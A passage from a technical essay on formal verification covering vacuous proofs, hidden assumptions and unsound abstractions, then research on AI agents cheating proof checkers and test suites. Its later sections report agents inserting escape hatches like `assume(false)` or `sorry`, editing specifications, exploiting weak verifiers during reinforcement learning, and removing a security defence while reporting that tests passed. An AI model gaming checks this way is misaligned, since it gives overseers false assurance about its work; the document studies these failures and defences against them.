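Hardware engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Many use model checkers, tools that explore the possible states of a system model to determine whether a formula about the system's behaviour over time holds. A model checker produces a counterexample when the formula fails, but most produce no evidence beyond that result when it holds.

Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, give the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system that never receives a request satisfies this formula vacuously. To rule that out, they ask for an interesting witness, a run of the system that satisfies the formula and contains a request.

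*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, 2001) detects such cases by making the formula harder to satisfy and checking it again. In the example, one replaces "grant" with an event that can never happen. If the system still satisfies the formula, no request can ever occur. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and could be strengthened without failing. Mei and Douglas's placeholder applies the same idea to a proof.

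Beer and colleagues covered a limited class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to a much richer logic and adopted a stricter test, which checks whether every part of the formula affects its truth in the system.

Studies disagree about how much a vacuous pass matters. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues as reporting that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which engineers did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. It adds that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. Both reports are plausible. The formula "if the memory fails, the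 alarm sounds" holds vacuously in a model where the memory never fails, and an engineer who left out memory failures on purpose would not mind. A vacuous pass is a reason to check whether the model should allow the missing event.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents and checks their work, reports that vacuity detection is now standard in commercial model checkers but that the hand-written checks in such agent software have no equivalent. For example, a rule that every test must pass also accepts a project with no tests.

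### An election protocol that never held an election

In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) found a vacuous safety property while translating published system designs from TLA+ into Verus. TLA+ is a language that describes a system by its initial states and permitted steps. One of the designs was a protocol for electing a leader among a group of computers, called nodes. Its main safety property, Agreement, is that no two nodes are leaders in the same election term.

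An AI agent asked to prove Agreement first claimed that it was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A second agent found that the first step was impossible. To start an election, a node had to message every other node, but the design required the set of all messages to equal two different sets at once. The first agent then proved Agreement by showing that no node in any group of two or more can become a candidate, let alone a leader.

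The vacuous proof concealed another defect. The attempted counterexample relied on a rule that cleared a node's vote mid-term, letting the node vote twice. This departs from the standard protocol and could have produced two leaders if elections had been able to start. Checking the design's liveness property, that some node eventually becomes leader, would have exposed the first problem immediately, because every possible run with three or more nodes violates it.

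Strelbytska and colleagues also screened their translations for properties that Verus accepts with an empty proof. They discarded as trivial or vacuous 145 of the 6,070 translations by a conventional program (2.4 per cent) and 1,235 of the 13,608 by AI agents (9.1 per cent). These figures are an upper limit on the number of contradictions this test found, because Verus can also prove an easy but meaningful property with an empty proof.

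A postcondition can require nothing of the program even if the precondition is fine. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes testing AI-written Dafny code by requiring at least one postcondition to mention a predicate or function from the accompanying specification. The paper acknowledges that this test misses a predicate defined as `true`. Other specifications constrain the program too weakly, and people have to compare them with the original request to notice the problem.

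### How to show that premises can hold

One example is enough to show that a precondition isn't contradictory. The original `withdraw` requires 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance, which a balance of 100 and an amount of 30 satisfy. A verifier could easily require such an example with every precondition.

The example proves only that the precondition allows at least one input. If the precondition were balance = 100 and amount = 30, the same example would satisfy it, and the certificate would cover only that input. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written Verus code, therefore requires each generated precondition to accept exactly the same inputs as a reference precondition. This catches preconditions that exclude valid inputs, but someone has to write a correct reference first.

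To show that a set of axioms is consistent, the programmer has to supply a model, which assigns a meaning to every symbol so that all the axioms are true. One example is not enough, because axioms usually make claims about infinitely many values. The two axioms about fees have no model. If the programmer restricts them to amounts of at least 1, a fee of 1 on every amount is a model, so the axioms no longer contradict each other.

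No algorithm can decide for every set of axioms whether it is consistent. Take any machine M, and add to the usual axioms of arithmetic the statement that M never halts. If M halts after k steps, those steps can be written out as a proof that contradicts the added axiom. If M never halts, all the axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, so they cannot contradict each other. An algorithm that decided consistency would therefore decide whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

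A proof of "false" shows that axioms are inconsistent, but finite evidence cannot always confirm that they are consistent. In practice, people check consistency by asking the verifier to prove something absurd and hoping that it fails. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) used such a test when they rewrote Dafny contracts without changing their meaning. They kept a rewritten contract only if Dafny proved it equivalent to the original and could not also prove the postcondition "false", which would have made the equivalence vacuous. A failed attempt to prove "false" is only weak evidence of consistency, because Dafny also fails to prove many true statements.

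### Conditions that the certificate leaves out

Premises can be consistent and still omit something the result depends on. Arithmetic is a common example. Dafny's `int` type contains all the integers, without limit, so Dafny accepts this function:

```
method deposit(balance: int, amount: int) returns (result: int)
  requires balance >= 0 && amount >= 0
  ensures  result >= balance
{
  result := balance + amount;
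}
```

Suppose the bank's production system performs the same addition on signed 64-bit integers, whose largest value is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. On common processors, adding 1 to that value wraps around to −9,223,372,036,854,775,808. The result is far smaller than the balance, and the proof of `deposit` doesn't apply because it assumes integers without a limit.

No bank account will reach that figure, so the hidden assumption is harmless here. But if the system stores cents in 32-bit integers, the largest balance it can hold is 21,474,836.47, which a large company could exceed. `withdraw` cannot overflow, because its precondition keeps the result between 0 and the balance. Floating-point numbers, which computers use to approximate fractions, lead to similar gaps.

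Verus makes this assumption explicit. As with `octuple`, it would reject a 64-bit version of `deposit` until the programmer added a precondition that keeps the result within range.

When an unverified caller violates a function's precondition, the guarantees of other verified functions can fail too. Suppose a web form calls `withdraw` to take 130 from a balance of 100, and `withdraw` returns −30. The program then passes this result to a verified function that calculates interest and requires a balance of at least 0. Dafny accepted that step because the postcondition of `withdraw` guarantees a non-negative result. That guarantee depends on the precondition the web form violated, so the certificate for the interest calculation no longer applies either.

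The usual remedy is to check the inputs at the boundary. A programmer can write a verified function that takes any two integers, calls `withdraw` if 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance, and refuses the request otherwise. This function needs no precondition about its arguments, so its certificate holds whatever the web form sends.

An assumption may also be in a file that nobody considers part of the specification. Strelbytska and colleagues found that many properties of the TLA+ designs they translated depended on conditions missing from the designs. Some were in the configuration file for TLC, the model checker the designs' creators had used, and others came from how TLC explores a model.

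A translator can make such a property provable by adding the missing condition, but every added condition weakens the theorem. For the 40 tasks in their benchmark, Strelbytska and colleagues compared the assumptions in each translation with those in the source and excluded any that a translator had invented. They concede they have no reliable way to decide when an added assumption is fair. Some are legitimate, since many liveness properties hold only if an action that remains possible eventually happens.

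### Sound and unsound abstractions

Most programs have too many possible runs for a verifier to check one by one. Many tools therefore analyse an abstraction, a simplified description of the program that a computer can handle. In *Abstract interpretation* (1977), Cousot and Cousot developed the standard theory of how to do this without missing errors.

Let C be the set of everything the program can really do, let A be the simplified description, and let γ(A) be the set of behaviours that A allows. The abstraction is sound if C ⊆ γ(A), meaning that A allows every real behaviour. If the abstraction is sound and nothing in γ(A) violates the safety property, then nothing in C does, so an analysis that raises no alarms proves that the program satisfies the property. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, an introduction to the theory, treats an abstraction that leaves out real behaviour as incorrect,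 because the analysis can then miss errors.

An interval is a simple abstraction of a set of numbers. If a program sets x to either 0 or 10, an analyser may record only that x lies in [0, 10]. If the program then divides by x − 5, the analyser calculates that the divisor lies in [−5, 5], which includes 0, and raises an alarm. The alarm is false, since the divisor can only be −5 or 5. The abstraction is still sound because it includes every value x can take, even though it also includes values x cannot take.

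Now suppose that x is an unsigned 8-bit value, so it lies in [0, 255], and that the program computes y = x + 1 as another 8-bit value and divides 100 by y. An analyser might use this rule for addition:

> If x lies in [a, b], then x + 1 lies in [a + 1, b + 1].

The rule places y in [1, 256]. This interval doesn't include 0, so the analyser certifies the division as safe. But an 8-bit value cannot hold 256. On a machine whose arithmetic wraps around, 255 + 1 gives 0, so the program divides by zero when x = 255. The rule is unsound under the definition because y can be any value from 0 to 255, and [1, 256] omits 0.

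The rule is correct for mathematical integers, and the analyser applied it correctly. A sound rule for 8-bit values would return [a + 1, b + 1] if b is at most 254, and [0, 255] otherwise. With this rule, the analyser would flag the division. If the programmer added a check that x is at most 254, the analyser would place y in [1, 255] and correctly certify the division.

Like the analysis of `deposit`, this one ignores the limits of machine integers. A reader of `deposit` can see the type `int` and ask whether the production system uses it, but the rule for addition is inside the analyser, where its users are unlikely to look.

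### Loops cut short and features left out

Some tools omit behaviour deliberately. A bounded model checker handles a loop by unwinding it, which means copying its body a fixed number of times and analysing the result as straight-line code. Consider a loop that fills an array with zeros:

```
i := 0
while i < n:
    a[i] := 0
    i := i + 1
```

Suppose a program runs a loop n times, writing to the next element of a 10-element array on each pass, and n can be anything up to 20. The eleventh pass writes past the end of the array. A tool that unwinds the loop 10 times and ignores longer runs will miss this error. Its result is correct for n ≤ 10, but if it reports only that the program is safe, it leaves out that condition.

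Bounded model checkers can prevent this with an unwinding assertion, a check that the loop has finished by the time the copies run out. With 10 copies, this check fails and the user learns that the bound is too small. With 20 copies, the tool covers every permitted value of n and finds the error. If n had no upper limit, no number of copies would be enough, and the proof would need a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass.

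Limiting the size of the system has the same effect. The model checker TLC explores every reachable state of a design, so its users usually have to restrict it to small configurations. Strelbytska and colleagues warn that it can then miss errors that appear only at larger scale.

Analysers for ordinary programming languages tend to leave out difficult features. When Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), they knew of no realistic whole-program analyser that did not make some unsound choices on purpose. For example, a program may read a function's name from a configuration file and then call that function. A sound analyser might have to assume that the program could call almost anything, which would produce a great many false alarms, so many analysers ignore such calls. Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly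 but deliberately omits specific features, and they urge researchers to state which ones.

This trade-off is reasonable for people who want to find bugs. According to *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the field, unsound verification tools are easy to design, but sound tools that always terminate are much harder. It adds that sound analysers with few or no false alarms exist in industry for specific families of programs and properties.

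Each feature that an analyser ignores is another hidden assumption in a certificate based on its results. If the analyser's documentation lists these features, a user may be able to confirm that the program contains none of them and rely on the result. Without that list, the absence of alarms doesn't certify the program, even if the analyser finds many real bugs.

### What a verifier can detect

A verifier could detect many of these failures from the material it already processes. It can search for an input that satisfies the precondition, try to prove "false" from the axioms, report any loop that exceeds its bound, and list every statement it accepted without proof. These checks will sometimes be inconclusive, and a well-designed tool would report that too.

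Other failures depend on facts that the verifier never receives. The code of `withdraw` does not show whether a web form will satisfy the precondition, whether two requests will arrive at the same time, or whether another team will rewrite the function with 32-bit integers. A better solver would not help, so someone who knows the system has to write these conditions down. The verifier can then use them as premises, or the program can check them as it runs.

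An unsound rule is harder to catch using the analyser itself, because an analyser that relies on the rule will give the same wrong answer every time it runs. Users need other evidence, such as a proof that the rules are sound, a second analyser with different rules, or a test on the real machine. For the 8-bit division, testing all 256 values of x takes a fraction of a second and exposes the error, although a single random test would have only a 1 in 256 chance of exposing it. A 64-bit addition has too many inputs to test them all, and tests of `deposit` with everyday balances would never come near the limit. The tester would have to think of trying the largest values, which the analyser's designer overlooked.

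## Tests of AI agents that assume what they were asked to prove

The contradictory premises in the previous section were mistakes, but an AI agent can also add a false premise to its own proof. If an agent is judged only by whether the verifier accepts its proof, assuming the conclusion works as well as proving it and takes much less effort. Researchers who test such agents therefore have to check the proofs the verifier accepts.

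### Statements that need no proof

Escape hatches, which let a verifier accept a statement without proof, exist because some facts lie outside the code. No proof about a banking program can establish that a disk keeps what the program writes to it, so the programmer has to assume it. Strelbytska and colleagues list hardware, libraries and the environment as the usual subjects of such assumptions. Some escape hatches also serve as placeholders while a programmer works on another part of a proof. These are common ones:

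| Feature | Language | What the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | Lean | The statement whose proof is missing |
| `assume` | Dafny, Verus | The stated fact, from that line onwards |
| `admit` | Lean, Verus | The current goal of the proof |
| Axiom | Lean, Dafny, Verus | A statement that other proofs can then use |
| Body marked as external | Verus | A function's postcondition, without a check of its body |

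Suppose an agent has to write a `withdraw` function in Verus that returns balance − amount, but its code returns balance + amount. If the agent adds the assumption that amount = 0, the two expressions are equal and Verus reports no errors. A customer who withdraws 30 from a balance of 100 would then have 130. Assuming `false` would make Verus accept any code, because a contradiction proves anything.

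### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on writing code together with a proof that the code meets a given specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each model received a file with gaps and returned only the text for the gaps. A script searched this text for ways of bypassing the verifier and inserted the text into the original file, which the verifier then checked. If either check failed, the model saw the error messages and could try again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

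The researchers looked for four kinds of cheating:

- using an escape hatch such as `assume(false)` or `sorry`
- replacing a postcondition with `true`, which the fixed file prevented
- copying the implementation out of the specification, which they could only partly prevent
- opening a comment in one gap and closing it in a later one, so that the verifier ignores the specification in between

They had anticipated the comment trick, but no model used it. They give no counts for the other three.

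The models together solved 82.2 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44.3 per cent of the Verus tasks and 26.8 per cent of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model for each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent, respectively. These rates include only solutions that passed both the script and the verifier. Without the number of rejected solutions, nobody can work out how much the script lowered the rates.

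Bursuc and colleagues also read five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source. They found no cheating that the script had missed, but about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. One specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input and occurred once in the result. One model returned an empty list for every input, which satisfies the specification because no number is in an empty list or occurs in it once. The model's proof was valid and it had not changed the specification, so it hadn't cheated.

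### Rejected edits in TLA-Verus

Strelbytska and colleagues, whose translations of system designs into Verus appeared in the previous section, run two automatic checks on each proof that Verus accepts. The first compares the agent's file with the original and rejects any change to the specification or executable code. The second rejects any escape hatch the agent added, even one it renamed or hid inside a macro (a shorthand that expands into other code).

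In the full system, the agent that writes the proofs cannot approve its own work, because only scripts running under a different user account can merge a proof into the main project. An agent can also try to avoid a hard proof by declaring the property false, so a second agent reviews such claims. This review revealed that the first step in the election protocol's counterexample was impossible.

They tested eleven models, with three samples per task and up to ten verification attempts per sample. On an existing benchmark of 150 short Verus functions, the share of tasks a model solved at least once ranged from 28 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B to 99.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5. On 40 longer tasks from their own collection, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all of them and the weakest model solved none. These figures exclude proofs that failed the checks.

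In 1,065 samples on the short functions, the model never solved the task. In 5 per cent of these, its final attempt was a file that Verus accepted but the checks rejected, because the model had edited the task's code or specification. The share was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6-terra and 24 per cent for Grok-4.5, or only about 18 and 5 samples. Claude Opus 5 failed three samples out of 450, none for this reason. The paper does not count escape hatches separately.

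On the longer tasks, such edits accounted for at most 1 per cent of failures. One likely reason is that the model returned only the body of the proof for these tasks and the test program supplied the rest, whereas for the short functions the model returned the whole file. The tasks also differed in length and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output format.

### What the counts measure

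The 5 per cent is a share of failures, so it isn't the rate at which models cheat. Roughly 1 per cent of the eleven models' 4,950 samples on the short functions ended in a rejected edit on a task the model never solved. The overall rate may be higher, because this analysis leaves out any task that the model solved in another sample.

The counts also don't show what a model intended. A model that returns a whole file may change a line because it believes the task contains an error, or because it copied the line wrongly. Strelbytska and colleagues point out that a model that considers an assumption missing would also have to edit the file to add it. A sample ended as soon as Verus accepted the file, so the model could not undo the edit afterward.

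An escape hatch left in a vericoding benchmark solution is just as ambiguous. The Dafny and Verus files already contained an assumption of `false` as a placeholder where the code was to go. The prompts for those languages told models not to use such features, but the Lean prompt allowed `sorry` in early attempts provided none remained at the end. A leftover `sorry` may therefore mean only that the model ran out of attempts. The certificate proves nothing either way, but the explanation matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

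Neither benchmark measures ordinary use, in which a programmer may ask for a proof without forbidding escape hatches, supply a false specification by accident, or let an agent work for hours in a large project. Any of these could raise the rate above what the benchmarks found. The rate could also be lower, for example if the agent can ask the programmer about a specification that seems wrong.

### Proving a different statement

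An agent that adds no assumptions can still change what it has to prove. It can weaken the postcondition, add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, or change the definition of a term in the specification. If a banking specification permits transfers only between "authorised" accounts, an agent could define every account as authorised and then give a valid proof.

In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) warns that language models rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving the two equivalent. He gives no figures. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong forum post that Jones links to, argues more broadly that people wrongly assume AI-written work is free of careless errors because it is formal. The post also points out that nobody can repair a broken proof by changing the theorem, whereas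 most changes to ordinary software also affect its formal specification.

The usual remedy is to have someone review the specification and then prevent the agent from editing it. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that a person review the specification while the verifier checks the agent's answer against it. Bursuc and colleagues prevent edits by inserting the agent's text into a file they control. Strelbytska and colleagues do the same for their longer tasks, and for the others they compare the files afterwards.

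Barring an agent from editing specifications is easy in a benchmark, where the specification never needs to change. In a working project, a new feature often needs a new postcondition, which the agent cannot add without that permission. Someone has to review each proposed change to the specification, and the certificate's reliability depends on that review.

### Training against an imperfect verifier

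Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. If the program accepts a wrong answer, training can reinforce whatever produced it.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a system whose main training reward was acceptance by the proof assistant Lean. One version learned to exploit this reward, and its developers identified nine patterns of cheating in its output. To detect them, they compared the structure of each proof file with the original problem. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a fault in Lean 4.9.0. Under some conditions, a proof-search command failed to mark an unfinished proof with `sorry`, so invalid proofs compiled. These cases show that models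 can learn to exploit such faults, but neither includes a comparison with the same training under a corrected verifier.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compares two verifiers on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes a set of trains and identifies those that travel east. The model has to find a general rule, such as that trains with a red car travel east. The simple verifier tests whether the model's rule gives the right answer for every train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars before applying the rule, so the list of names fails but the rule about red cars still works.

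The researchers trained two copies of a model in the same way, except that one used a simple verifier and the other a stricter one. Midway through training, a gap opened between the scores that the two verifiers would give the first copy, and it kept growing, while the gap for the second copy stayed near zero. Because only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the simple one caused the shortcuts.

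The researchers also tested existing models. The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which developers had trained with verifiable rewards, used shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral used none. These models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker. Together, the models used 40 shortcuts in the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 in its ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini used 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

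Some models wrote the list as a rule, such as "a train travels east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to disguise the list. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so the models put the list in that form.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured what a model loses when it learns from a flawed reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of written rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each action had ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer could work out exactly which ones determined each decision.

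Apart from penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, the true score was

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the cited features that matter and R is the share of the necessary features that the model cited. Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three. Then P = 3/8, R = 1 and F₁ is about 0.55. A flawed verifier that asks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give full marks.

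The researchers trained the model with the exact score and with several flawed versions of it, then measured the exact score on 96 cases from rules the model had not seen. The exact score was 0.731 before training.

| What the training verifier rewarded | Score from that verifier | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | Same as true score | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features were sufficient | 0.940 | 0.667 |
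| Whether the model cited the necessary features (R alone) | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether it stated the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Under the sufficiency reward, the model learned to cite more features, which raised its training score and lowered its true score. When the verifier checked only the decision, the model got full marks almost immediately and learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors in the verifier slowed learning but did not cause this kind of exploitation. In ten further runs with other set-ups, the sufficiency reward always produced a lower true score than the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the difference varied too much to support a general estimate.

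Neither experiment used a program verifier, and each flawed check was correct about what it tested. The listed trains did travel east, and the cited features did determine the decision. The closest equivalent in program verification is a weak specification. If developers rewarded a model for any verified version of `withdraw`, it might learn to write one that returns 0, which the original postcondition allows.

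### Test suites and model judges

Much of the evidence that AI agents cheat comes from tasks graded by test suites, which are easier to cheat than proof checkers. An agent can edit a test or write code that returns the expected output only for the tested inputs. A proof that covers every input rules out this special-casing if the specification correctly states what the code should do.

In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, to contradict the instructions. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 81 per cent of cases. One agent removed a defence against session hijacking that the task had told it to keep, then reported that all tests passed. The rate is so high partly because no honest solution could pass. It shows that many agents cheat in that situation, but not how often they cheat on ordinary tasks.

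Their remedy uses the proof assistant Lean to check the task before an agent starts. One AI agent translates the instructions into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. Lean then checks a proof that no program can satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this method certified a conflict in 51.1 per cent of the altered tasks. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1 per cent, compared with 39.8 per cent for a language model acting as judge. But it also raised false alarms on 6.0 per cent of unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3 per cent for the judge. Biyani and Dvijotham judged 52 of 60 certificates faithful to the original task, so a valid proof of conflict can still rest on a bad translation.

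A language-model judge has a different weakness, because persuasive or confusing text can change its verdict. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent trained against a verifier that relied partly on such a judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the judge to approve wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training with a model judge did no measurable harm. Their judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and the rest of the score came from exact calculation.

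Confusing text cannot get an invalid proof past a proof kernel unless the kernel has a bug.

### What filters catch and miss

It is easy to detect when a Lean proof relies on an unproved assumption, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified software repositories, accepts only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A theorem that depends on `sorry` counts as unproved, and any other axiom leads to rejection. The most common cause of rejection was a command that evaluates a claim with compiled code instead of Lean's kernel. An agent that uses this command isn't necessarily trying to cheat, but its proof then also relies on the compiler being correct.

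A list of permitted axioms also excludes axioms nobody anticipated. A search for forbidden features offers less protection, because an agent may find a loophole that the search doesn't cover. The search in TLA-Verus also ignores escape hatches that were already in the task, so it would miss a false assumption there.

Comparing the text of two statements can miss a change in meaning. Lean looks up some definitions automatically, such as the test for whether two values are equal. If an agent supplies a test that always returns true, a theorem that two files are equal becomes trivial to prove, though its wording doesn't change and the proof needs no new axiom. *Vero* therefore flags definitions that return a constant and definitions that override the standard library. The benchmark treats a definition that does both as cheating, but lets a language model decide when a definition does only one,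 which reintroduces the weakness of model judges.

Developers also tend to write these filters after the cheating they detect has appeared. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* identified its nine patterns by studying a model that had already learned to cheat. If developers add such a filter to the reward, further training can reinforce any trick the filter misses.

Projects outside benchmarks usually need some escape hatches for their hardware and libraries, so a filter that rejected every escape hatch would be unusable. The filter can instead report each one, along with the theorems that depend on it, for a person to approve. The report would not reveal the empty list that was accepted as a sorted one, because the specification was too weak from the start and the proof needed no escape hatch.

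## Audits of whether specifications say what was asked

Someone has to compare a specification with the original request to discover that it accepts an empty list as a sorted one. In 2026, several research groups made such comparisons systematically and found many faults in specifications written by AI systems and in those written by people.

### Three checks on a verified program

*Verified but Vacuous* argues that a single "verified" rate combines three separate questions:

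1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does at least one postcondition refer to a predicate or function from the accompanying specification?
3. Does the specification require what the user asked for?

Its example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification defines a predicate, `MaxCorrect`, but the program has no postcondition. Dafny then has nothing to prove about the result, so the program passes the first check and fails the second. Adding a postcondition doesn't help if the predicate is too weak, as in this version:

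```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7] this program returns 0. Dafny accepts it, and the postcondition uses `MaxCorrect`, so it passes the first two checks. It fails the third because the predicate does not refer to the list. A faithful predicate would require the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it.

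To measure the gap between the first two checks, the researchers rebuilt a published system that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. They ran it ten times per problem with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short programming exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
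| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs that passed the second check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checked other properties of these programs, such as whether they terminate, but proved nothing about their results.

The most likely reason is the prompt. Its worked example contained a method without a postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs, and the model produced programs of the same form. *Verified but Vacuous* therefore criticises the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality rather than the system it rebuilt. The experiment shows that a system can report 99 per cent verification while proving almost nothing about what its programs return. It doesn't show that Opus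 4.7 can't write postconditions, or that other verified code usually lacks them.

Many of these programs were correct anyway. On HumanEval, 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed the standard tests, and 77.4 per cent, or 1,270 programs, passed a harder set. Dafny had accepted 1,625 programs, so at least 355 of those failed the harder tests.

The 1.9 per cent figure may be too low, because the second check looks only at names. For `withdraw`, the postcondition result = balance − amount is everything the bank wanted, yet it would fail the check because it uses no named predicate. The paper acknowledges that a missing reference does not prove that a certificate is vacuous. The 5.3 per cent of programs with any postcondition is a safer figure to quote, as an upper limit on the share whose certificates covered the result.

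### Certified programs that fail tests

The same researchers built their own system, VCG, in which seven AI agents divide the planning, specification, programming and proof. VCG rejects any component that fails the second check, so all 18,008 of its verified components passed it. For the third check, the researchers had VCG translate its programs into Rust for two benchmarks, then ran hidden tests on the programs in which every component had a certificate.

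On the first benchmark, MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 certified programs (11.48 per cent) failed the tests. On part of *VeriContest*, the benchmark of AI-written Verus code, 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) failed. The researchers did not determine the cause of each failure. The specification may have been weak, the translation from Dafny to Rust may have introduced an error, or the test itself may have been wrong.

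A program that passes its tests can still have a poor specification. If the body of `Max` returned the true maximum, it would pass every test on lists of non-negative numbers, but `MaxCorrect` would be just as weak. *VeriContest* tests for this by turning the postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false, then running it on outputs known to be right or wrong. A good postcondition accepts all the right outputs and none of the wrong ones. `MaxCorrect` fails because it accepts the wrong answer 0 for [5, 3, 7].

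*Verified but Vacuous* applied *VeriContest*'s full set of checks to the 1,316 certified programs that had passed the hidden tests, and 535 (40.7 per cent) passed them all. The full set also compares each precondition with a reference, so some of the other 781 may have failed only because their precondition differed from the reference.

This gap is larger than the 14.82 per cent and suggests that much of the evidence for these programs came from the tests. A weak specification does no immediate harm when the program happens to be correct. But if an AI system later rewrites the program, the same specification will also accept a wrong version.

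### Errors in specifications that people wrote

Researchers usually judge AI-written specifications against human-written ones. CLEVER, a Lean benchmark published in 2025, has 161 human-written specifications, each paired with an English description of a short programming exercise. A model must write its own specification from the description, without seeing the human one, and then prove the two equivalent. Next, it must write a program and prove that the program meets the human specification.

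Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the whole CLEVER benchmark. The agents could report that a task was impossible if they gave an argument. From these reports, the researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding and are correcting the benchmark.

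In 48 of the 80, the writer had made a mistake with Lean itself. The most common, in 15 entries, was to confuse "and" with "if". Someone who specifies `withdraw` might intend:

> If 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance, then result = balance − amount.

With "and" in place of "if … then", the specification requires 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance to hold for every input. Programs don't control their inputs, so none can meet this specification.

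Another 12 entries lacked brackets. Suppose a specification for the length of a string should state that the result is 0 exactly when the string is empty, and that a rule C, which fixes the length of longer strings, also holds. The writer types "result = 0 ↔ empty ∧ C", where ↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". Lean parses this as "result = 0 ↔ (empty ∧ C)". For a non-empty string, the part in brackets is false whether or not C holds, so the formula is true whenever the result isn't 0, and a program that returns 5 for every non-empty string would satisfy it.

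Other references described the wrong task. One reference for a cipher shifted the letters in the wrong direction, so it specified decryption instead of encryption. Another specified the smallest prime in a list when the exercise asked for the largest.

An impossible specification wastes effort but cannot lead to a false certificate, whereas a weak or mistaken one can. The agents often proved programs correct against faulty references. Of 81 faulty entries (the 80 references and one with a broken helper function), Claude certified a program for 34, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries whose type of error tends to weaken a specification, but on only 21 of the other 64. A finished proof is therefore poor evidence that the specification is right, and proofs may be easier to finish when the specification is wrong.

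The final list of faults came from Claude's runs, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi independently flagged 77 of the 81 entries between them, which suggests that the list doesn't just reflect one model's habits. Sosso and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1, whose training data predates the benchmark, on a random sample of 16 entries. It flagged 7 of the 9 faulty references and none of the others.

The exact total depends on judgement, though reclassifying a few entries would not change the overall finding. For example, one exercise asks for the case of each letter to be swapped, but its reference requires only that each output letter have the opposite case, so "a" could become "Q". The audit counts this as an error, although the same paper elsewhere calls it a defensible reading. The rate of one half comes from a single research benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues' small hand check of the vericoding benchmark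 found faults in about a quarter of the specifications. Neither figure is an estimate for industrial software.

### What an equivalence proof can settle

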